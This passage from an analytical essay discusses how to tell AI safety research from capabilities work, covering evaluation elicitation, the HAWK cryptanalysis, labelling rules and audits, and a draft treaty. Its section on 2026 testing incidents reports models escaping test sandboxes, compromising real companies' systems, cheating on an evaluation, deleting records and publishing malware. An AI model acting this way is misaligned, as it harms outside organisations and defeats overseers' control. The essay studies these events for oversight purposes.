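A benchmark is only one part of this process. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), Barnes explained that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR, her non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks of an evaluation as a protocol. The evaluators fix irrelevant failures on development tasks, run the model on separate test tasks, and look for signs that the result is misleading. METR starts from a threat and considers how much evidence each test provides about it. A paper that offers only a set of hard tasks, without specifying a threat or a threshold, provides much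 less than such an evaluation.

### Why weak elicitation understates risk

In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) gives several reasons for improving a model somewhat before measuring its capabilities. People may steal the model, retrain it or, if its weights are public, download and modify it. Even if nobody can, the users of a popular model will try a great many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they will find. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

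METR advises evaluators to handle a failure according to how easy it would be to fix. If the model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions, the failure is "spurious", and evaluators should fix it or count the run as a success. If the model keeps reasoning wrongly about a difficult concept, they should try to improve its performance on the development tasks but accept any remaining failures on the test tasks. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

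Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a clear example of a spurious failure. A researcher asked the model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on published attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model replied that this was impossible and didn't seriously try. The researcher wrote that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, then sent a few more short, encouraging messages. Within about a week, the model had found an attack on the weakened version at least 200 times as fast as the best earlier one, though the full cipher is still secure. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have wrongly recorded that the model couldn't do this.

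### How much elicitation adds

One simple form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with the security company Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. They found that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical hacking tests allow, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8 percent of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average.

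UK AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. It also found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, which would put the model at about 17.5 percent at 10 million tokens. If the threshold for extra safeguards were 20 percent, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would report that the model was below it, even though the model would succeed 30 percent of the time for an attacker who paid for 50 million.

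The effect is also large when evaluators measure the length of task a model can handle. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

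Outside hacking, the gains vary a lot. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much more than the usual budget on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
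| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models varied widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering are unsurprising because the usual budgets were already large. More spending therefore doesn't always reveal more ability. METR (2026) considers a raw score adequate when extra spending hardly changes it, but wants a metric that accounts for spending when returns are high.

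Elicitation can also overstate what a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told after each attempt whether it was right, but only 8.3 when they weren't. Somebody breaking into a computer usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, while somebody relying on a model's scientific advice may not. Evaluators should give the model only the feedback that the person in their threat analysis would have.

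### The case for each label

The case for the safety label is that the result informs a decision to restrict or protect a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests done before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. The researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a skilled attacker with a large budget could turn it into. Overall, these versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. Wallace and colleagues report that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, and they kept the more dangerous versions private.

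The case for the capabilities label is that much of the work is reusable outside safety. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Such a gain would also be valuable to a product team. UK AISI wants shared elicitation practices across the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities". According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has released its platform for running evaluations on a massive scale, which a company could presumably also use to test commercial agents. Scores can also serve as advertising, since a model that does well on a hard hacking test is probably a good programmer.

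Wallace and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, so at least part of their method came from product teams. Borrowing a method that product teams already have doesn't speed up AI development, but there is a capabilities externality if evaluators improve the method and pass it back.

### Evaluation tasks as training targets

A test with automatic scoring is easy to adapt for training a model. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that the scoring rubric can become the reward and the test cases the training examples. It recommends doing this for skills that safety research needs, and warns against "general capabilities dressed up in safety language".

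A measure of risk can become a measure of commercial progress, as happened with the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as part of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was tracking whether models could act autonomously, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks was a key part of its "Medium" risk level. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the benchmark had become a standard metric in releases of leading models. OpenAI had stopped using it because test material was increasingly getting into models' training data (contamination). This can happen by accident when developers collect text from the web, so contamination alone is weak evidence that anybody trained for the test on purpose.

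Researchers have deliberately trained models on the kinds of hacking task used in evaluations. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a contestant has to find a hidden piece of text in a deliberately flawed system, and evaluators often use these challenges to measure a model's hacking ability. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes training models on 486 successful attempts at such challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a way to train agents without running any challenges. Both projects measured their success on the same three benchmarks, including Cybench. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) presents a tool that generates new challenges, explicitly for both training and evaluation.

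This shows that people who measure danger and people who build better hacking agents want the same tests. Wallace and colleagues used Cybench to decide when to stop training their hacking version of gpt-oss, and CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero used it to show that their agents had improved. None of this shows that researchers trained on the test questions themselves. Wallace and colleagues did train their biology version partly on questions from published tests, but they didn't release that version.

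Training on a test also spoils it as a measure of risk, so METR recommends that developers keep solutions to test tasks out of training data. Keeping the tasks themselves private helps keep the measurement valid and gives product teams less to train on.

### Applying the three criteria

Most dangerous-capability evaluations are safety research by topic, and the 2026 count of conference papers gives them their own category. But an assessor who reads only the task descriptions can easily misclassify work. SWE-bench Verified tests software engineering, so a typical topic list would exclude it even though it originated in a risk policy. A paper on training a hacking agent might be included because it reports results on Cybench. The assessor would avoid both mistakes by looking for a threat and a threshold as well as a test.

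The intent criterion separates these cases better. The gpt-oss study had an immediate safety aim because it estimated risk to inform a decision about release. CTF-Dojo did not, because it aimed to produce a better hacking agent, even though defenders may use that agent. SWE-bench Verified qualifies as safety work by OpenAI's account of why it built the benchmark, but the use of its scores in later product announcements does not.

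Under the impact criterion, an evaluation lowers risk mainly by changing what somebody does. The risk it removes is roughly

s = p × d × a × h

where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, d is the probability that the test detects this, a is the probability that the developer then adds safeguards it would not otherwise have added, and h is the risk those safeguards remove.

Suppose p is 10 percent, a is 80 percent and h is 0.5 percentage points. A test with weak elicitation that detects 40 percent of dangerous models removes 0.016 points of risk. Better elicitation that raises detection to 90 percent removes 0.036 points, which is 0.02 more. If each day of faster AI progress adds 0.01 points, as in the earlier examples, the better elicitation reduces risk overall only if it speeds up progress by less than two days. If the developer would release the model whatever the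 score, a is zero and even a perfect test removes no risk by this route. A weak test can be worse than none, because a developer that sees a low score may drop safeguards it would have kept without a test.

### Dividing a project by component

The parts of an evaluation differ in ways that a single label does not show. For example, a hypothetical project might have $1 million to test whether a new model could carry out serious cyberattacks.

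| Component | Cost | What it produces | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | $100,000 | An account of who could do what harm | Safety |
| Task design | $200,000 | Tests of the skills that harm requires | Safety, unless the plan lets product teams train on the tests |
| Measurement | $250,000 | Scores to compare with the threshold | Safety |
| Reusable tooling | $150,000 | Software for running agents | Divided by planned use |
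| Further training for performance | $300,000 | A model that is better at hacking | Safety only if the plan keeps the model and the recipe out of products |

If the company expects to use 40 percent of the tooling's running time for risk tests, $60,000 of the tooling's cost counts as safety work. The safety share of the project is then 91 percent if the tests, the trained model and the recipe stay with the evaluators. It is 41 percent if the plan also lets product teams use them, because the task design and the further training then have mixed aims. Labelling the project as a whole would count 100 percent of it as safety work in both cases.

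These labels depend on what the plan allowed when the company approved the funding. If a product team later uses the recipe without any such plan, that use gets its own label, as later uses of interpretability research do.

A company might prefer a simpler rule that never counts tooling or further training as safety work. Under this rule, 55 percent of the spending counts if the tests stay private. The rule is easy to check, but it gives no credit for thoroughness. A company that skipped the further training would spend $700,000 and still report $550,000 of safety work, although its evaluation would be more likely to miss a dangerous model.

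One weakness of the split is that measurement and tooling overlap. Part of METR's definition of a spurious failure is that a fix for one set of tasks works for nearly all others, so the repairs evaluators most need to make are also the ones a product team could most easily reuse. Many of these repairs are small, and product teams have probably made them already, so the effect on AI progress is likely to be slight. Evaluators can therefore count routine fixes as measurement and list separately only what somebody would keep afterwards, such as a software package, a data set or a model's weights.

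### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is an experimental digital signature system, a way to verify that digital information is authentic, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard when an Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in the relevant branch of cryptography set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, they developed an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

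The discovery was both new offensive knowledge and the basis for a fix. HAWK's designers could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, though Anthropic notes that this would remove many of the reasons to choose HAWK. The standards body could also choose something else. Anthropic told the designers in June, and in July it published the attack and notified the standards body's public mailing list. No production system used HAWK, so attackers gained very little, while future users avoided a system weaker than its designers had believed. The impact label for the attack is probably safety, with the harm from the new knowledge deducted from s.

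The labels by topic and intent are less clear. Weaknesses in cryptography are a security problem that exists independently of AI, so under ETO's rule for network intrusion the attack would not count as AI safety research, although measuring what Claude can do to a cipher does. The intent looks mixed, since Anthropic wanted both to show what its model could do and to help strengthen cryptography, and such a demonstration is also good publicity.

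It also helps to classify the components of this project separately. Besides the attack, the wider project produced software that let Claude search for attacks on AES autonomously, and a public benchmark called CryptanalysisBench, built with academics at three universities. The benchmark's impact is undetermined, because it will help outsiders track a dangerous ability but somebody could also use it to train models to break ciphers, much as others have done with capture-the-flag challenges. The AES and HAWK attacks also need separate labels. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality, and only the HAWK attack gave anybody a system to repair.

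The verdict on HAWK depends heavily on the fact that it is not in use. A working attack on a deployed cipher could help criminals immediately, while replacing the cipher might take years. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need to decide how to handle such a discovery, and says the decision will require input from academia, government and industry.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Safety evaluations can also cause harm directly. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS reports that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

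Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, more than 141,000 runs according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

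Some features that make these tests informative also made the accidents worse. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its products. Running them this way is standard practice because a refusal would hide what a model can do. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Evaluators who follow UK AISI's advice on larger budgets will give models even more time to act, so they will also need stronger isolation.

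Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Tests of the models' capabilities had therefore revealed something about their inclinations that Anthropic's other pre-release testing had missed. This knowledge is valuable for safety, but some of the harm involved in gaining it fell on outside organisations.

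The evaluations were still safety research by topic and intent. The harm should count in the impact estimate for those particular runs, but it doesn't determine how to judge every hacking test Anthropic has done. Defenders of such tests can fairly argue that stopping them would leave developers to discover the same behaviour after release. But the incidents show why a safety label shouldn't be enough to get an experiment approved. If a law paused advanced AI development but exempted safety research, these evaluations would probably have qualified, so a regulator would have to require isolation from real systems separately.

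Isolation won't cover every case, because some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at UK AISI, where Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions after evaluators deliberately gave it internet access for a test. Evaluators who need a connection should have to state which outside systems the model may interact with and have a way to block its access to all others.

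### Conditions for the safety label

An evaluation project should get the safety label as a whole only if it has a named decision that the result can change, limits on reuse, and a record of what the evaluators shared with product teams.

Before the test, evaluators should state which decision it will inform, who will make that decision and which results would change it. The gpt-oss study only partly met this condition. OpenAI had to decide whether to release the model, but METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) found that the company had not published clear criteria for when a model reaches the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. It adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including several that improved elicitation. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI tested the model more thoroughly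 after the review, but not what score would have stopped the release.

OpenAI describes its decisions as holistic, which is defensible because a fixed score can mislead if the test turns out to be flawed, and safeguards matter as well as ability. But a company can still write down a threshold and depart from it, as long as it gives its reasons. METR suggests that a developer could share its thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before an evaluation, even if it has to update them for new tests. Someone other than the developer can also make the decision. For HAWK, the decision was the standards body's choice of a signature system.

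Limits on reuse should apply mainly to test tasks, training recipes and the weights of models that evaluators have made more dangerous. A blanket ban on sharing tooling would do more harm than good. METR reports that at least one government unit uses its evaluation platform, and without shared tooling other evaluators would have to build their own. Product teams at large developers already have software for running agents, so a public version probably adds little to what they can do.

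The record should list anything that reached a product team, but an evaluation with such entries can still be labelled safety research. If evaluators tell colleagues that a model keeps abandoning long tasks, finding the problem still counts as measurement, and the product team's time fixing it counts as product work. If a company has no such record, an assessor can still label the threat analysis and the measurement as safety research, but should leave the further training undetermined.

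## Writing a labelling rule from the three criteria

The verdict on the HAWK attack took several paragraphs to argue, and a company with hundreds of projects can't do that for each one. It needs a written rule that two assessors can apply separately and usually agree on. Its writer has to decide what the rule will be used for, define the unit to be labelled, pick a primary criterion, add a check from another criterion, provide for mixed and undetermined work, and set a review date.

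A labelling rule starts with what the label will be used for, because a wrong label does different harm in reporting, funding, publication and permission. Each use therefore needs its own way of handling doubtful cases. A statistician and a regulator would need different rules even if they agreed on every definition.

| Use of the label | Primary criterion | Check | Doubtful work |
|---|---|---|---|
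| Counting papers across a field | Topic | Impact, judged by what the experiments measured | Leave it out every year |
| Reporting a company's safety share | Intent | Topic | Report it on a separate line |
| Awarding grants | Impact | Topic | Consider it if no company would pay for it |
| Publishing a method | Impact | Topic | Hold it back until someone has reviewed it |
| Permitting work under a restriction | Topic | Impact | Refuse until the regulator has ruled |

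Other pairings are possible, but topic has to come first for permission, because a researcher who risks prison must be able to tell beforehand whether a project is legal. That row omits intent because good intentions don't make a dangerous method safer. Some existing laws ignore intent for similar reasons. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, says that supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence under US export law whatever the supplier intended.

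The rule should also distinguish "mixed" projects from "undetermined" ones. A project is mixed when the assessor knows the facts, some support the safety label and others count against it, and further evidence won't change that. It is undetermined when facts are missing, so the rule should require a named person to reassess it by a set date.

### A portfolio of ten projects

Suppose a company runs ten projects that cost the same. Its assessors judge intent by the immediate aim of whoever approved the money.

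| Project | Topic | Intent | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpretability study | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| 2. Preference training for a product | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Dangerous-capability evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Agent tooling for those evaluations | No | Yes | Undetermined |
| 5. Misuse filters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Reward-gaming fixes | Yes | No | Undetermined |
| 7. Capability forecasting by a safety team | No | Yes | Undetermined |
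| 8. Accuracy improvement | No | No | No |
| 9. Training efficiency | No | No | No |
| 10. Long-input architecture | No | No | No |

Projects 4 and 7 fail on topic because the company's topic list doesn't cover software tools or forecasts. The reward-gaming project fails on intent because a product manager ordered the fixes after customers complained about programs that passed their tests and did nothing else. The preference training is routine, like the hundredth RLHF run in the earlier verdicts.

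The company's safety share is 50 percent by topic, 50 percent by intent and 20 percent by impact. It is 20 percent if a project must meet all three criteria and 70 percent if meeting any one is enough. The impact figure counts only the clear cases, and would rise to 60 percent if all four undetermined projects turned out to reduce risk.

Topic and intent each give a figure of 50 percent, but for different sets of projects. An assessor using topic and an assessor using intent would give the same label to only six of the ten projects. They would be expected to agree on five by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.2. Anyone comparing two companies' safety shares therefore needs the lists of projects as well as the totals.

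The choice of criterion also determines which changes a reader can see. Suppose next year the company cancels the misuse filters and spends the money on a second round of preference training for its product. The topic share stays at 50 percent and the share that meets at least one criterion at 70, but the intent share falls to 40 percent and the clear impact share to 10. If the company reported only its topic share, it could truthfully say that its safety effort hadn't changed.

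### Whole labels, fractions and a mixed line

With whole-project labels, each project counts as safety work entirely or not at all. These labels are quick to apply and easy to check, but the labeller has to choose one or the other for projects such as the reward-gaming fixes. Here, the safety share is either 20 percent or 70 percent, depending on those choices.

A simple fractional scheme, which looks fairer, gives a project a third of a point for each criterion it meets. This portfolio's safety share is then 40 percent, the average of its shares under the three criteria (50, 50 and 20 percent). The interpretability study gets two thirds of a point because it meets two criteria, but no one has shown that two thirds of the work on it served safety.

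Under a better scheme, the company would report what fraction of the money it would not have spent without the safety reason. That fraction is well defined, but the reported figure is usually a manager's guess. Three projects (1, 3 and 5) meet both the topic and the intent criterion, and four more (2, 4, 6 and 7) meet one of the two. If the company counts the first group fully and its managers guess a quarter for each project in the second, its share is 40 percent. If they guess three quarters, the share is 60 percent, and an auditor would struggle to show that either guess was wrong.

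Fractional labels work when someone can measure the quantity being divided, as in the earlier split of an evaluation project by component. If evaluators account for 60 percent of the agent tooling's running time in the computing logs, 60 percent of the tooling's cost can count as safety work.

Reporting the remaining cases on a separate "mixed" line is more honest than assigning them a fraction. If the company didn't divide the tooling, it would report 30 percent safety, 40 percent mixed and 30 percent other. Readers could then put the safety share anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, depending on how much of the mixed work they count. Dividing the tooling by running time changes the report to 36 percent safety, 30 percent mixed and 34 percent other.

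Researchers may put work in the mixed line to avoid classifying it. A company may also quote the safety and mixed lines together in its press releases. The rule can limit both problems by requiring a one-sentence reason for every mixed project and allowing only the safety line as the headline figure. If the mixed line keeps growing, the definitions probably need revising.

### A rule the company could adopt

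A rule for this company's annual report could fit on half a page:

1. **Use.** The label is for the annual safety share. It does not permit an experiment or clear a paper for publication.
2. **Unit.** Label each project as it stood in the approved budget. Divide a project only where logs of hours or computing jobs support the division.
3. **Primary criterion.** A project passes on intent if the person who approved it recorded, before work began, that its immediate aim was to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
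4. **Check.** A project passes on topic if its main subject, judged by the work actually done, is on the published list.
5. **Result.** A project that passes both tests is safety, a project that passes one is mixed, and a project that passes neither is other. If a record is missing, label the project undetermined, leave it out of the safety line and name someone to settle it within six months.
6. **Review.** Revise the list every December. After any change, relabel the previous three years and publish both sets of figures.

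The rule leaves out impact because the company can't determine it for four of the seven projects with any claim to the label. A fuller report could give dated impact verdicts for the largest projects. Clause 6 covers changes to the list of topics. If the company added forecasting, project 7 would move from mixed to safety, and the safety line would rise from 30 to 40 percent with no new work.

An experienced research director could sort ten projects in a few minutes without a rule, and might do it better, so people may object that a rule is bureaucratic. But the next director would sort them differently, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the research had changed or only the person labelling it.

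### How people would game each criterion

The three projects that meet no criterion are accuracy improvement, training efficiency and the long-input architecture. Their teams could still try for the label, and what they would work on depends on which criterion they try to meet.

Under the topic criterion, the accuracy team can rename its project "reducing false statements", which raises the topic share to 60 percent. An assessor can tell that only the name has changed if the experiments still count only right answers. The assessor can also compare the project's titles in the budget and the safety report. If many titles changed soon after the company published its topic list, the list probably caused the changes.

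Under the intent criterion, the manager of the training-efficiency project can write, perhaps sincerely, that cheaper training will let the safety team train more models. What happens afterwards is better evidence than this statement. If the product team received the method in March and the safety team had still not used it in December, the stated aim had little influence on the project. The same sentence about safety appearing in twenty different proposals is another sign of this.

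Researchers can manipulate the impact criterion through their estimates. The architecture team can argue that longer inputs will help monitoring software read an agent's full log, which makes s positive, and that a competitor was about to publish the same design, which makes t almost zero. An assessor should compare the claim about the competitor with what the company tells its investors. If it tells them that it is a year ahead, at least one of the two statements is false. An assessor should also be suspicious if r changes from one proposal to the next or if a proposal omits tests of general capability.

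A manager can exploit the choice of unit as much as any of the criteria. If the company merges the evaluation and training-efficiency work into one project called "safe scaling" and labels it by its larger stated purpose, the safety line rises from 30 to 40 percent. Clause 2 prevents this only if the budget was set before the merger, so an assessor should look for projects whose boundaries changed after approval.

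Requiring two criteria helps less if both depend on what the team writes. The accuracy team, for example, could reword its title and proposal in the same afternoon. The check should therefore use other evidence, which is why clause 4 is based on the work actually done. Checking a random sample of projects would catch some of the remaining errors.

People will game any rule to some extent. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* compares this to corporate tax avoidance, where multinationals can use audited books to prove they followed the law while still achieving maybe 80 percent of what it was meant to prevent. With that much avoidance, a ban on dangerous research would have failed, whereas a safety share would be misleading but could still show a trend.

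### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is a detailed example of a rule for restricting research. Article VIII defines the research that the agreement restricts, and all other research stays legal. The agreement does not define safety research.

The article lists four categories of research: better methods of training general-purpose AI, distributed or decentralised training, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The categories are defined by topic, but the two on training also include conditions about consequences. A better training method is restricted only if it would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed. Distributed training is restricted if it would allow development outside monitored facilities, or if its designers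 optimised it to evade the limits on computing. The chip categories have no such conditions of their own, although an opening sentence limits the whole article to research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

The effect clauses used to be much broader. An earlier text, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covered any change to the methods behind leading models that would improve their capabilities or make AI cheaper to develop or use. It also restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That text would have covered many safety projects, including most improvements to RLHF, because they tend to make models more capable. The later draft permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that work doesn't advance general abilities.

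The narrower wording protects more harmless work, but it lets small advances through. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. Suppose the company's training-efficiency project saves 10 percent, which nobody would call dramatic. Eleven such projects together would cut the computing needed by a factor of 3.2, slightly more than a typical year's progress. A regulator who judges them one at a time might never find a project to stop. The draft partly addresses this by dividing restricted research into banned work and "controlled" work, which governments monitor. But work must count as restricted before it can be controlled, so the regulator would have to judge a series of related projects together.

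The whitelist in the later draft limits training runs of more than 10²² arithmetic operations (about a week's work for 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips) to approved techniques. Inspectors compare the training code with the list, so they don't have to predict what a new technique will lead to. Unlisted techniques are forbidden in any run of that size, which reverses the default for research topics, where an unlisted topic is legal unless it meets the general test.

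It would also apply to safety techniques, so a new training method that only made models more honest could not be used in a large run until the agreement's technical body approved it. That body can also authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for runs above the general ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these as specialised runs for purposes such as "narrow safety". The exceptions appear in the article on training, so a team may be allowed a larger training run for a safety purpose, but not banned research.

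Elsewhere in the draft, intent hardly matters except when developers exceed the training limits without authorisation. The agreement then assumes that they were trying to build superintelligence, and nobody has to prove it.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, interprets the categories, answers researchers' questions and decides which restricted work to ban. The technical body's director-general can change a category's boundaries immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto a change. A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years.

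### Objections to the draft

In the essay, the lawyer objects to any ban that defines what it forbids by its outcome. A law against "AI that could cause human extinction" can't be enforced in time, because the proof would come only when the disaster happened. The draft is partly open to this objection, since it defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But its operative rules can be applied before such a system exists, because they use limits on computing, lists of techniques and counts of chips, much as nuclear agreements use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

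The essay also argues that company lawyers would probably get round computing limits, and that thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without help, would be better. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. This reply is convincing for a rule that has to work before training starts. Capability thresholds could still govern whether developers may keep or use a model they have already trained.

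The effect clauses are harder to defend, because they require the same kind of forecast. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up on how governments could check compliance, acknowledges that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and leaves open which research to restrict. One of its proposals is to have AI systems screen all code at high-risk organisations. In its example, the system finds that some code implements a new training algorithm and is therefore restricted research. That finding is based on novelty and includes no estimate of effect. If inspectors worked this way, the words "significantly" and "dramatically" would not exempt any research, and a new algorithm for making models more honest would be reported as restricted.

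The whitelist also comes too late to stop most small discoveries. Scher cites research on the innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. The whitelist applies at ten times that number of operations. So it could keep a new technique out of large, monitored training runs, but it couldn't stop anyone from inventing the technique.

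*Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments should restrict research as well as computing, because better algorithms could eventually let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware. Measures to prevent superintelligence would then have to be much more intrusive, and would fail sooner. This is a good argument for restricting some research if one accepts that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, but it doesn't show that officials can identify which research to restrict.

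The restriction would also slow safety research, particularly on new training methods that need large models to test. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to last for decades if necessary and include alignment research among the work to do during it. Existing models would remain available, and researchers could retrain them with up to 10²³ operations. That would be enough for much interpretability work, but probably not for testing whether a new method still works on much larger systems. Whether slower safety research is worth accepting depends on r, the risk added by each day of faster progress, which MIRI evidently estimates to be very high.

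Another worry is that the rule amounts to letting a committee decide, and that governments and companies will put pressure on it. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can easily weaken the limits, because changes need the agreement of every council member. That is true of formal amendments, but the Research Controls division can also reinterpret what counts as restricted, and a series of lenient interpretations could weaken the limits with much less publicity. Scher also warns of the opposite problem, that governments might use such powers to suppress legitimate research, or suppress it by accident through poor implementation.

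Article VIII has no deadline for answering researchers' questions and doesn't require the division to publish its rulings. Adding both would help. If the division published its rulings, a researcher with a borderline project could look up how it had treated similar ones, and outsiders could see whether "significantly" had changed meaning over time. Some rulings would have to stay secret because they describe a dangerous method, but the division could still publish the category, the decision and the date.

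## Records an auditor could inspect

The company's half-page rule depends on records made before and during the work, such as a manager's approval or a log of computing jobs. An outside auditor can sample the work labelled as safety research and check whether those records exist and support the label. Readers can use the resulting error rate to correct the published safety share.

### The audit in order

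The auditor first obtains the version of the written rule that applied during the audit period. Without it, the auditor can only report that they would have labelled some of the work differently. The auditor should also find out when the company adopted the rule, because if it did so after calculating several possible safety shares, it may have picked the definition that gave the highest one.

The auditor then adds up the jobs in the computing logs and compares the total with the computing that the company owned or paid for. If the company paid for 100 units and the logs account for 80, someone has to explain the other 20. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, points out that such gaps could mean that a company doesn't fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor.

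An auditor who reconciles the totals can also find what the company left out. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes two clusters of computers at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory ran its finished models for users on separate machines, so the development logs didn't include that work. Suppose a company organised this way uses 6 units of computing for safety research, 54 for other research and 60 to serve customers. Safety research is then 10 percent of its research computing but 5 percent of all its computing, so the company has to state which total its published percentage is based on.

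The total should also include unfinished jobs. About 40 percent of the Shanghai laboratory's jobs failed, and the completed ones used only 20 to 30 percent of the computing. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of another cluster used to develop language models, found that jobs cancelled by their users used the largest share of chip time. Researchers may cancel a run because they already have the answer they needed, so an auditor who counted only completed jobs would leave out a lot of real research.

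The auditor should then draw a sample, choosing both the items and the period. Suppose safety tests use 16 percent of a company's research computing in each of the two weeks before a release, and 3 percent in each of the quarter's other ten weeks. The company could truthfully report 16 percent for its best week, although the quarter's average is about 5 percent. Anthropic's estimate of about 6 percent covers a single week in July 2026, so an auditor would want to compare it with other weeks.

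Two people then relabel each sampled item separately, using the project's description, code and proposal but without seeing the company's label. The auditor includes some work the company didn't record as safety research, so that the labellers can't assume the answer. They will sometimes disagree, as ETO's coders did on a quarter of published papers. A third person should settle these disputes, and the auditor should report how many there were, because otherwise readers may think the company was dishonest when the rule was vague.

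The auditor traces each item to its original records only after this step. The approval should appear in the finance system with the same date as the copy, and the logged job should have run the code that the relabellers read. The final report gives the number of failures out of the number sampled and separates wrong labels from missing records. A missing record may only reflect poor record-keeping, but under the company's rule either kind of failure removes the project from the safety line.

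### Evidence for each criterion

Each criterion calls for different records, and people could stage any of them.

| Criterion | Record | What it can prove | How people could stage it | What confidentiality may hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Project description | The stated subject | Copy words from the topic list | Unannounced products |
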